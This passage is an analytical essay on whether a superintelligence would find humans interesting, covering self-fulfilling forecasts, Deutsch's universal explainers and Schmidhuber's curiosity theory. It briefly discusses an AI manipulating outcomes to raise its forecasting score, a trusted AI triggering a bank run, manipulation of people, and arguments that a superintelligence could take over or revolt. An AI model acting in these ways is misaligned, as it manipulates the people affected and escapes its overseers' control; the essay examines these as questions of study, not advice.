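Suppose the people of a seaside town dislike crowds. If the radio forecasts that a share *P* of them will go to the beach on Saturday, the share that goes is *R*(*P*) = 0.8 − 0.6*P*. If the forecast is 80%, so many people stay home that only 32% go, and if it is 20%, 68% go. But if the radio forecasts 50%, 50% go, so the forecast is correct even though it has changed what people do.

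*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) proved that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's response is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, and the possible outcomes lie within fixed bounds. Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts that year. For a single share the proof is short. Because a share must lie between 0 and 1, the difference *R*(*P*) − *P* can't be negative at *P* = 0 or positive at *P* = 1. Since the difference never jumps, it must be zero for some *P* from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. The published proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to several quantities.

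*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that to find that point, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster still has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

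Individuals are also harder to predict than crowds, because a small change in a forecast can flip one person's response. Suppose a café regular decides to order coffee if the barista announces less than a 50% chance that he will, and tea otherwise. Any single probability she announces will be badly wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can overcome this problem in a limited sense by choosing partly at random which forecast to announce. The barista could toss a coin each morning to decide between announcing 49.9% and 50.1%. He would then order coffee on about half of all mornings, close to her average forecast, and her forecasts would pass any accuracy check too coarse to distinguish the two numbers.

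Perdomo's method needs no prior knowledge of how people will respond to a forecast, since the forecaster learns from the results of earlier ones. But he also shows that such forecasts can be useless, because they can match what happens on average while explaining none of the variation. A barista could have a good forecasting record in this sense and still have no idea what a customer will order.

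This difficulty arises when people hear the forecast. A superintelligence could avoid it by keeping quiet, as long as it also didn't act on the forecast in a way they noticed. The barista would reveal her prediction, for example, if she started making the flat white as soon as her regular walked in. Aaronson notes that a predictor can keep its forecast secret and still prove that it knew, by putting the forecast in a sealed envelope for the person to open afterwards.

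Some public forecasts give the forecaster power over the outcome. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who copy what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. If nearly everyone is a copier and trusts the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was available, because the announcement decides the outcome. A superintelligence that depositors trusted could therefore cause a bank run by predicting one.

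An AI might make outcomes more predictable without anyone intending it. Developers could reward it for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives honest probabilities the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns that when the forecast does affect the outcome, such rules need not lead the AI to a self-consistent forecast, one that remains accurate after it has influenced events. One reader of the piece explained that the AI can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable.

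### What the limits protect

These limits are strongest for exact trajectories, such as the words someone will say in an argument next March or the minute they will leave the house. They restrict predictions about character and habits much less, because these persist through many small disturbances. If a man has been generous for forty years, a forecaster can expect him to be generous next year without tracking the molecules in his brain.

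The difficult cases are those where someone is torn. A woman with two equally attractive job offers might choose one because she slept badly, and that small difference could alter the next twenty years of her life. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts most people's choices of dinner, film and socks but keeps getting their most consequential decisions wrong. If chaos or freebits affect human behaviour at all, they could plausibly affect those decisions. Even so, a predictor with detailed information about the woman could have predicted that she would take one of the two jobs, with about even odds for each.

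These limits usually matter less for predicting crowds, because individuals' unpredictable choices cancel out when they are independent. They may not cancel out when one person's choice affects millions of others, as an assassin's or an inventor's can, though historians still dispute how much lasting difference a single person can make. A superintelligence might therefore forecast a city's milk consumption very accurately but be much less sure who will govern the city in thirty years.

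Heninger and Johnson hope that unpredictability would also make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator needs to know how people will respond. That is reasonable for a plan that depends on one person's exact reaction months from now. But a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Heninger's example, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, similarly objected that he had calculated the unpredictability of a table with nobody playing, which doesn't limit how skilled a player can be. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the limits are real but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

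Complete control of a brain would be very hard. According to AI Impacts, it would take corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. Most control is much cruder. A jailer who locks a prisoner in a cell knows where he will be at nine o'clock, even without being able to predict what he will think about that night.

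## Whether general intelligence is universal, and what follows for humans and AI

A superintelligence that could predict much of what people do might still be curious about what they will think of next. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, offers a reason to think so. He holds that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they could eventually explain anything that any mind could. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every mental ability that people have, would then be a person like us, though perhaps a much faster one. Concluding that humans and AI would stay curious about each other requires further premises, and universality counts against one of them.

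### From universal computers to universal explainers

With the right program and enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Deutsch used washing machines to explain the appeal of this universality. Half a century ago, the electronics in a washing machine could only run a washing machine. Manufacturers now program a general-purpose chip for the job because that is cheaper.

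Deutsch built on this idea in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has defended it in essays and interviews. His argument runs:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, within the limits of its speed and memory.
3. The human mind, which is the program running on that brain, can create and understand any explanation.
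4. So no other mind can understand something that people could never understand.
5. So an AGI would be a person who differs from us only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to catch up in both.

Step 1 has the best support. Deutsch says in "Creative Blocks" (published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) that it follows from the known laws of physics. A Quanta Magazine columnist (2015) was slightly more cautious, describing this deduction as something one could attempt.

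Step 2 is plausible because a person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can follow the instructions of any program. Real brains have finite memory, but so do laptops, and Deutsch pointed out to Pinker that a laptop behaves exactly like the ideal machine until it reaches its limits.

Step 3 is about software. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) followed the philosopher Karl Popper in saying that people create knowledge by guessing and criticising their guesses. For example, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Deutsch argues that statistical learning can't replace this guessing, because it only chooses among explanations that somebody has already thought of. In his view, anything that can make and criticise such guesses is a person. "There can be only one type of person: universal explainers,"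 he says in a line that appears in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*. He told Nautilus that his word "people" includes any beings elsewhere in the universe with the same creative ability.

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. Deutsch told Pinker that a universal computer can run a program for speaking any language but doesn't come with that program, so the problem is creating the knowledge needed to write it. The same is true of brains. If steps 1 and 2 are right, some program would let a brain with enough memory understand whatever an AGI understands, but a person may be unable to acquire that program by learning. A ten-year-old could work through a calculation in quantum mechanics by following written rules and still have no idea what it was about.

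Deutsch defends step 3 by asking anyone who doubts it for an explanation. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that declaring something beyond human understanding without saying why is a bad explanation because people could say it about anything. He compared it to the theory that a robot with a prepared script had replaced his interviewer a minute earlier. He said that there are reasons for real limits. For example, mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, meaning no proof can settle them either way. Even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties without being able to calculate its values.

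He concedes that no experiment could refute his view. His argument shows that nobody has yet demonstrated a limit on what people can understand, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Creatures with such a limit might be unable to explain what they were missing.

### Apes and quality superintelligence

According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that humans can't, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested something similar about AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. He pointed out that some people are normal in most respects but can't recognise simple tunes.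 If a person can lack a whole ability because one mental module is missing, there may be other modules that no human has ever had.

Deutsch responds to such arguments that any module of this kind must itself be a computer, because it can only exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals. If someone were born without whatever part of the brain produces love, an implant that did the same computation would let them feel it.

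Bostrom could accept all of this. He wrote that if humans can eventually build a superintelligence of any kind, they can indirectly achieve whatever it can. He and Deutsch differ more over what people could understand without a superintelligence's help.

Deutsch's view of apes shows why that matters. He told Patel that engineers could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he thinks doing so would be highly immoral. In that sense even an ape could understand quantum mechanics, but apes as they are now are not physicists' intellectual equals. To be an AGI's intellectual equals, people would have to be able to learn its ideas, with extra memory and speed where necessary. Deutsch believes they could, because humans, unlike apes, already run the right kind of program.

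His evidence for this difference is that apes copy useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. Patel objected that a cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump at the handle, as if testing a theory. If cats have limited creativity, he argued, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program for jumping onto branches, which happens to work on door handles too. He thinks animals can handle new situations but can't tell a story about them.

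Deutsch also argues that, since humans have this ability and apes don't, the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He concludes that a single idea could be all that programmers need to create an AGI. But a small difference may depend on everything around it, just as the instruction to add yeast is useless without the rest of the bread recipe. The argument also doesn't show that the change that produced humans was the last of its kind. If that change made humans universal explainers, there is nothing further to reach, but step 3 was supposed to establish that it did.

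### People who find easy tasks hard

Patel tested step 3 on humans. He cited a national survey that put 21–24% of American adults in the lowest band of literacy, and said people in that band cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, in principle. He said that brain damage prevents it in some people, but that a problem affecting nearly a quarter of adults can't lie in their hardware. He compared them to the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He argued that people who can't read a driving licence in effect belong to another culture, and would have to learn far more than vocabulary to join his.

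Patel thought differences in brainpower were a simpler explanation. He said identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replied that something unnoticed, such as an aspect of the twins' appearance, might lead different parents to treat them alike. Pinker agrees that genes can affect test scores by such indirect routes, but he doesn't think anyone can dismiss the twin results.

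Deutsch's replies leave almost no evidence that could count against step 3, because whenever people fail at something he can say they lack the culture or the motivation. Step 3 may still be true. But a superintelligence would deal with people as they are, and an adult who can't add up a deposit slip can't help it with physics today, whatever the reason.

Even the most capable people have limited time and memory. Suppose an AI produced a proof a billion lines long. A mathematician who checked one line a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to read it. She might confirm that every line follows from earlier ones without seeing why the theorem is true. Her abilities would differ from the AI's only in degree, but in practice the AI would understand something she didn't.

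Deutsch's answer is step 5, that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. A company might also have an AGI running decades before surgeons could connect comparable hardware to a brain, and nothing in Deutsch's argument limits that delay. If people did connect themselves to such hardware, more and more of their thinking might happen there, and an AI could then have less reason to be curious about the part that was still human.

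### A year of thought in 53 minutes

Suppose an AGI is exactly like a person except that it thinks 10,000 times faster. It does a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes. If it asks somebody a question and she takes ten seconds to answer, it has had the equivalent of 28 hours to think about the question too. While a scientist spends a year on a problem, the AGI can put in 10,000 years' worth of thought, almost twice the time since people invented writing.

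In their conversation, Pinker and Deutsch agreed that experiments would slow such a mind down. A two-year clinical trial takes two years however fast an AI thinks, so thinking alone wouldn't let it advance medicine rapidly. But mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. Even in medicine, the AGI could do 20,000 years' worth of thinking about what the results might mean during those two years, and by the end it might have considered everything a human colleague would suggest.

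If speed is the only difference, the number of AGIs also matters. Eight billion people do as much thinking as 800,000 of these AGIs, assuming that both think for the same share of the day. A single AGI would add very little to humanity's total, while eight million would do ten times as much thinking as everyone alive. Deutsch notes that an AGI would have to share its possessions, including hardware, with any copy it made of itself. This might keep numbers down for a while, but it gives no reason to expect them to stay below 800,000.

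### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" and "universal"

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers over whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves.

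Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines (Turing's idealised universal computer), and so can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all. Musk sided with Hassabis.

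Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, with LeCun among the co-authors, replied that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Several different ideas are in play here, two of which share the word "universal" with Deutsch's:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal computer | A machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory |
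| Universal explainer | Deutsch's term for a mind that can in principle create and understand any explanation |
| General intelligence, as Hassabis uses it | The ability to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data |
| Universal intelligence | The ability to act intelligently in every computable environment |

Nobody in the dispute claims that humans have universal intelligence. Hassabis claims only that they have general intelligence, assuming unlimited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues think it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately universal computers. They add that even if brains do qualify, their finite memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny share of possible problems. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method works best for every problem.

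Ten light switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings. There are 2^1024 possible rules for which settings turn a lamp on, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so learning one almost always means memorising all 1,024 answers. With 100 switches, the list would have more than 10^30 entries, which no brain could hold.

No AI could hold that list either, so the calculation doesn't put AI in a higher class than people. The calculation also doesn't refute Deutsch's claim, which is about explanations, because a list without a pattern contains nothing to explain. A mind might be able to understand every explanation even if it could learn hardly any of the possible rules.

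The system Goldfeder and colleagues propose is harder to reconcile with a lasting role for humans. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to beat humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful things humans can't. They hope it would fill the gaps in human abilities, but people couldn't be sure of staying better at any task. They also expect specialised systems to outperform a single general one, and a system built only to fold proteins would have little use for people's ideas about anything else. Pinker raised a similar objection to AGI when he asked Deutsch why anyone would want a single machine that could both fly across the Atlantic and do brain surgery.

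### Predicting an idea before anyone has it

If people keep having new ideas, it might seem that a superintelligence could never fully predict them. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting the content of a discovery requires making it first. If a journalist predicts in full on Monday the theory that a physicist will come up with on Friday, the journalist already has the theory, so it isn't new on Friday.

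Deutsch gave Pinker the example of asking someone in 1900 how to generate plenty of electricity in the year 2000. Nobody would have said the answer lay in the properties of uranium, which scientists had hardly begun to explore. A machine designed to use only the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant in 1900 would never have invented nuclear power.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The argument is strong, but a predictor can still predict someone else's results. A maths teacher who sets her class a puzzle on Monday knows what some of them will have discovered by Friday, because she already has the answer. She won't learn any mathematics from their solutions, though she may not know which pupil will solve it first.

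A superintelligence far ahead of us could be in the teacher's position. Deutsch's own account allows for this. He told Patel that nothing less than an AGI could have anticipated the idea that people would want smartphones, but that an AGI could have had that idea. So Popper's argument rules out predicting human ideas only when those ideas would also be new to the AI.

Universality gives an AI another way to predict people. By step 1, it could simulate a person, within the limits set by chaos and measurement, and a fast enough simulation would produce that person's new idea before the person did. Deutsch says that an AGI's choices will be hard to predict "without running it", and his view of the mind implies the same about a human. This doesn't rule out prediction by simulation, because a simulation runs the program.

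Popper's rule would still hold, since the AI would already have the idea by the time it predicted it. On Deutsch's view, the AI would also have created a second person to get the idea. In "Creative Blocks" he wrote that depriving such a program of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery. That is a serious moral objection, but it would restrain only an AI that accepted it. Step 1 therefore lends support to premise 1 of the argument that a superintelligence would lose interest in us, which is awkward for anyone who relies on universality to keep humans interesting.

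### What mutual curiosity would require

If Deutsch is right, humans and AI could each understand what the other came up with, given enough time and memory. To stay curious about each other's ideas, both would have to value new explanations and keep producing ones the other lacked. It is easy to believe that a fast AI would keep producing them, but harder to believe that humans would, since the AI might be able to work out the same explanations more efficiently by itself.

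Even humans have not always valued new explanations. Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could think creatively, but their cultures suppressed almost all innovation, so in a typical generation nobody invented anything. If he is right, universal explainers can go for a very long time without explaining anything new. That would also give an AI that wanted human ideas a reason to let people live freely, because people under its control might stop having new ideas.

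Pinker and Deutsch disagree about whether an AI would value explanations. Pinker argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so engineers could ask it for a new melody or a new cure without giving it any other desires. Deutsch replied that a creative system can't have fixed values. He said a machine looking for a source of electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and would have got stuck if it couldn't revise the values behind its choice.

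This is a good reason to expect a creative AI to revise its intermediate aims, but it doesn't show that the AI would come to value explanations for their own sake. The machine might study uranium intensively, then lose all interest in physics once it had enough electricity.

Deutsch's view of creativity also implies that nobody can guarantee an AGI would stay curious about humans. He says an AGI could learn to win at chess but could also choose not to, or give up on winning halfway through a game to play the most interesting moves instead. He also says nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it.

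The best case for a lasting human contribution is that there are too many possible ideas for anyone to search them all. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that appears in Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, Deutsch writes that we are "only just scratching the surface" and always will be. Where a mind looks depends partly on where it starts. Deutsch told Pinker, quoting the philosopher William Godwin from memory, that two boys who walk side by side through the same forest don't have the same experience. He added that each is also walking through his own problems. A slow thinker with an unusual problem might therefore find something that a much faster one missed.

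That makes it likely that humans would sometimes have ideas that were new to an AI, but they wouldn't be the only source of such ideas. Developers could give a million AGIs different upbringings and different problems, and each could search for ideas 10,000 times faster than a person. Humans would then be one slow group of searchers among many. An AI might still listen to them, since it could do other work while they spoke. Whether listening would be worthwhile depends on gains from trade as well as curiosity.

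Deutsch expects AGIs and humans to live freely together as fellow citizens, provided people give AGIs full rights and bring them up as members of an open society. His hopes for coexistence don't depend on curiosity. In Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he describes trying to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. He told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe.

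But people have often harmed one another even though they were all universal explainers. Deutsch himself mentions slavery and the burning of heretics. He thinks modern societies do much better, and told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilisation. Even if AGIs became dangerous just as rarely, a dangerous AGI that thought 10,000 times faster than the police would be much harder to stop than a dangerous human.

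## Whether what can be predicted is uninteresting

Premise 2 is that a superintelligence would have no interest in what it can predict well. If "interest" means curiosity, the premise has some support, because people tire of a card trick once they can see how it works. But a bridge player who can guess most of her partner's bids may still enjoy working out the rest, and a list of random numbers bores people even though nothing is harder to predict. Testing the premise requires a more precise account of what curiosity responds to, and researchers who build curious machines have proposed several.

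### Surprise and learning

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the surprise of an event by its probability. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a result with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits and a toss of a fair coin carries one. Surprise alone isn't enough to make something interesting, because the thousandth toss of a fair coin is as surprising as the first, yet the tosses don't stay interesting.

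Information gain measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. For each hypothesis, we multiply its new probability by log₂(new probability / old probability), then add up the results. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the first toss comes up tails. She had given tails a 25% chance, so the surprise is two bits. She now knows the coin is fair, which is an information gain of one bit. Each later toss still surprises her by one bit, but her information gain is zero because she already knows which kind of coin it is.

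Schmidhuber's own measure is compression progress, the number of bits a learner saves in describing its observations when its model improves. Prediction and compression are closely related because a learner can give short codes to the events it expects and long codes to the rest. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets the curiosity reward for an improvement at

reward = *C*(old model, history) − *C*(new model, history)

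where *C* is the number of bits it takes to describe everything the learner has observed so far. Both models have to describe the same history. Otherwise a learner that improved its model while collecting new data could seem to have got worse, simply because it had more to describe. Newton's law of gravity is one of Schmidhuber's examples of a large saving, since a few symbols shorten the description of every falling apple.

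Information gain and compression progress usually rise and fall together, but they can differ, as the digits of π show. A learner that only studies how often one digit follows another will never predict the next digit better than chance, so it gains nothing from reading more. But a short program generates all the digits, and a learner that found it could store the ones it had already seen in far fewer bits. In Schmidhuber's (2010) *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, a learner can therefore have fun either by compressing its existing data better or by collecting more. So an AI with a large archive of human records could keep making discoveries about people for some time after it had stopped observing them.

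### A thousand choices

Suppose a researcher has recorded 1,000 of a man's yes/no choices. Without a model of him, each choice takes one bit to describe. With a model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% probability to each guess, each choice it predicts correctly takes about 0.152 bits (−log₂ 0.9), and each one it gets wrong takes about 3.32 bits (−log₂ 0.1). The total is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32, or about 469 bits.

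| Model | Bits to describe the choices | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | none |
| Right 90% of the time | 469 | 531 |
| Right 91% of the time | 436 | 33 |
| Still right 91% of the time | 436 | 0 |

In the last row the model still gets 90 choices wrong, but the learner earns nothing because it has stopped improving.

These figures leave out the length of the model, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, include in a full count. If the rule that raised accuracy from 90% to 91% took 40 bits to write down, a learner interested only in this man would lose seven bits by adopting it. But if the same rule worked equally well for all eight billion people, it would save about 260 billion bits on a thousand choices from each of them, so a tiny improvement in predicting one person can be a major discovery about people in general.

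On this account, premise 2 is true of perfect prediction but not of merely good prediction. Schmidhuber accepts that curiosity rewards vanish once a predictor is perfect. But the 436 bits left in the example might be pure chance, or they might contain a pattern that would raise the model's accuracy to 99% and save over 350 more bits. So a defender of premise 2 should say that a superintelligence loses curiosity about whatever it can no longer learn to predict better. This condition is harder to meet than premise 1, and today's models of individuals are far from meeting it.

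### The noisy TV

The earliest artificial curiosity had a flaw that bears on the hope that humans would stay interesting because they are unpredictable. Schmidhuber recounts that he rewarded his 1990 system in proportion to its prediction errors, optimistically assuming that large errors meant there was a lot to learn. An agent built that way will seek out randomness, because randomness keeps producing errors. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead.

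Researchers now call the flaw the noisy TV problem, after an agent that sits in front of a screen of static and never leaves. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent, which was rewarded for prediction errors, took much longer to learn its way to the goal when the television was there.

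Later methods try to distinguish between errors that more learning would remove and randomness that would remain. Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions does this directly. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red boxes, each containing a new but easily learned geometric pattern, and blue boxes full of white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement soon learns to ignore the blue boxes and open the next red one, although it has never seen the pattern inside.

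Another method trains several models at once and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. On static, the models should all settle on the same average guess, so the disagreement fades. In random network distillation, which Burda and others also introduced in 2018, the agent tries to predict a fixed neural network's output for each scene it sees. The scene fully determines that output, so the agent's errors mostly reflect how unfamiliar the scene is.

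A person could be like a noisy TV to a learner of this kind. If no amount of study would show which of two equally good jobs a woman will take, the learner would lose interest in her choice, as it would in the contents of a blue box. Chaos and unmeasurable quantum states might keep people from being fully predictable, but they would not make people interesting. A man who tossed a coin before every decision to stay unpredictable to a superintelligence would make himself less interesting to it.

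A superintelligence might also lose interest in people who could still teach it something, because a curious learner has to choose between subjects. Schmidhuber says a learner gets bored even with things it could still learn to compress, if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. For example, a biologist may spend her career on cancer even though she agrees that there is more to discover about the common earthworm.

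### Knowing when to give up

A learner also has to choose what to study before it knows what it will find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a forecast of compression progress and ask how well past progress can support that forecast.

They consider a learner that tries increasingly complex models of some data, measuring complexity in bits. The gap *g* is the difference in complexity between the most complex model it has tried and the last one that helped. On the simplest of their three assumptions about what data the world contains, the most complex useful model will on average be about *g* × 2^−(*g*−1) bits more complex than the last useful one found so far. This is 0.31 bits after a gap of five bits and 0.02 bits after a gap of ten. The decline is slower if data with short descriptions are more likely. If data that a computer can generate quickly are also more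 likely, a learner that has searched for long enough should expect no further progress.

The mathematics involves running times far too long for any physical computer, so we can't use it to estimate how many years a superintelligence would persist with anything. But it shows that giving up after a long search that finds nothing can be rational even when something remains to be found, so an AI might stop studying humans while there was still something to discover about them.

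But these assumptions may not fit the real world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that living things, the weather and the climate have structure at many scales, so each discovery raises new puzzles. A geneticist who has worked out what a gene does can then ask how the cell switches it on and off. If so, a long record of discoveries is a good reason to expect more, and a curious AI would be slower to give up on biology. This reasoning covers human bodies and brains, but also every other species.

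### Whether human culture would stay new

An AI that came to understand how people work might still be curious about what they produce. In *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if an observer who stopped learning at any point would get worse and worse at predicting later ones. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict.

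Static isn't open-ended for anyone, because predictions of it get neither worse nor better. Pop music is open-ended for most listeners. Someone who stopped listening in 1975 would be very bad at guessing what this year's hits sound like, while someone who had kept up would do much better.

By this definition, what is interesting depends on the observer. Club chess players may keep learning from each other's games, but a program that already knew all the typical mistakes would learn only which of them a given player tends to make. Herrmann and Schmidhuber likewise say that interestingness is a relation between an object and its learner. Humans and AI systems learn differently and know different things, so they may not learn from the same objects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting. Even then, an AI might learn nothing from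 humans, just as a professor can share a first-year student's taste in physics without learning any physics from the student's essays.

In a weak sense, human culture would probably stay open-ended for a superintelligence. If long-range forecasts about individuals are as limited as they seem, no AI could work out today who will be prime minister in 2060. Once that person takes office, knowing their name will help an AI predict what newspapers print for years. New slang and new celebrities meet the definition in the same way.

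An AI could learn a name instantly, though, and facts of this kind would hold its curiosity only briefly. A new branch of mathematics or a new form of music could occupy it for longer, but only if it hadn't already thought of the idea itself. Deutsch's theory of universal explainers left open whether people would keep producing such things, and the definition of open-endedness doesn't settle the question. No experiment can settle it yet either, because the only observers available for testing are humans and present-day AIs.

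One of Schmidhuber's early designs gives a reason for doubt. He describes a system he built in the late 1990s, in which two learning programs proposed experiments to each other and bet on the outcomes. When they made opposite predictions, the loser paid the winner, so each program profited only from patterns that its opponent didn't yet know. If a superintelligence played this game against a person, it would win nearly every bet until the person stopped accepting them, and then neither would earn anything. Two superintelligences could keep the game going much longer, which fits Schmidhuber's forecast that AIs will be most interested in one another.

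### Puzzles made from hidden seeds

A superintelligence that wanted compression progress could also get it much faster from sources other than people. It could build devices that generate complicated data from a short hidden number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. According to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky raised this objection during questions after Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference hosted by Yudkowsky's institute.

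For example, a device might turn a 256-bit seed into a billion bits that look random. Until the AI learns the seed, it needs a billion bits to describe the sequence. Once the device reveals the seed, the AI needs only those 256 bits and the short program that turns them into the sequence. The reward is almost a billion bits, nearly two million times what the researcher's model received for its first improvement on the man's thousand choices.

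At Musk's figure of a terabit per second, a computer could deliver a thousand such puzzles every second. Eight of these computers could send as much data as all eight billion people talking at once at one kilobit per second each, and most of what the people said would be nothing new. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that an AI with this goal would need neither humans nor art. The scheme seems hollow to people, but an AI that wanted only simple explanations of its observations would have no reason to mind.

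Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the same objection to Steve Rayhawk and examines when it works. If the AI counts only the length of a description and not its running time, learning the seed would not shorten its description of the sequence. Without knowing the seed, it could already write a short program that stores the first few hundred bits, tries every possible seed until one reproduces them, and prints the rest.

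However, there are 2^256 possible seeds, a 78-digit number, and no computer could try them all. Schmidhuber designed his principle for learners with limited computing power, and Looks points out that the objection holds for them.

If Anyone Builds It reports no answer from Schmidhuber. The New Atlantis's live blog of the talk (2009) covers his examples of robots, caricatures and music but not the questions. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for a discussion of the problem but presents the analysis as his own. Schmidhuber's papers do suggest two possible replies.

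Schmidhuber's theory doesn't require curiosity to be an AI's only goal. The critics describe a superintelligence with a single overriding aim, but he writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that someone has set them. He adds a curiosity reward because it helps a learner explore when other rewards are rare, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. An AI with other goals might well pursue those instead of building puzzle boxes.

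His simplest formula for combining the goals adds the curiosity reward to the external one, so a billion bits per box could outweigh everything else. Designers using his framework could choose another formula, such as one that caps the curiosity reward. But any protection for humans would then come from the external goals, not from curiosity.

The other possible reply is that the puzzles are shallow. Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that artificial data may yield some progress at first and then nothing more, unlike most of nature. A puzzle box has nothing left to discover once it is solved, so an AI that wants to understand the world has good reason to avoid puzzle boxes. But a reward measured in bits doesn't distinguish deep discoveries from shallow ones, and the AI can always build another box. The paper also gives the Game of Life and the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed fractal, as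 artificial objects that seem to have depth. An AI could explore those without our help.

Looks proposes changing the reward instead. The AI would get full reward for progress on books or human faces and none for progress on a sequence from a puzzle box. He admits this is less elegant but thinks it may be more practical. It would also give up the idea that interest in humans follows from curiosity alone, since the AI would be interested in faces only because somebody had decided they mattered.

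The hidden-seed objection weakens the hope of saving humanity by denying premise 2, because a superintelligence could have things to learn from us and still ignore us if it had found something more rewarding to study. The objection doesn't support premise 2 itself, since it doesn't show that humans would be boring.

### Boredom

In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou describes boredom as a functional state, meaning one defined by what it does. Boredom alerts an agent that a situation is less engaging than it expected, and pushes it to do something else. He argues that learning machines need boredom because without it they might keep learning the same fact. On this view, a program that changes tasks when its learning levels off is bored, whether or not it feels anything.

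A predictable situation doesn't necessarily cause boredom. A lifeguard who hoped for some activity may find a quiet afternoon tedious, while a parent watching the same pool is delighted that nothing is happening. If Elpidorou is right, whether a superintelligence got bored with humans would depend on both what it wanted from them and how well it could predict them.

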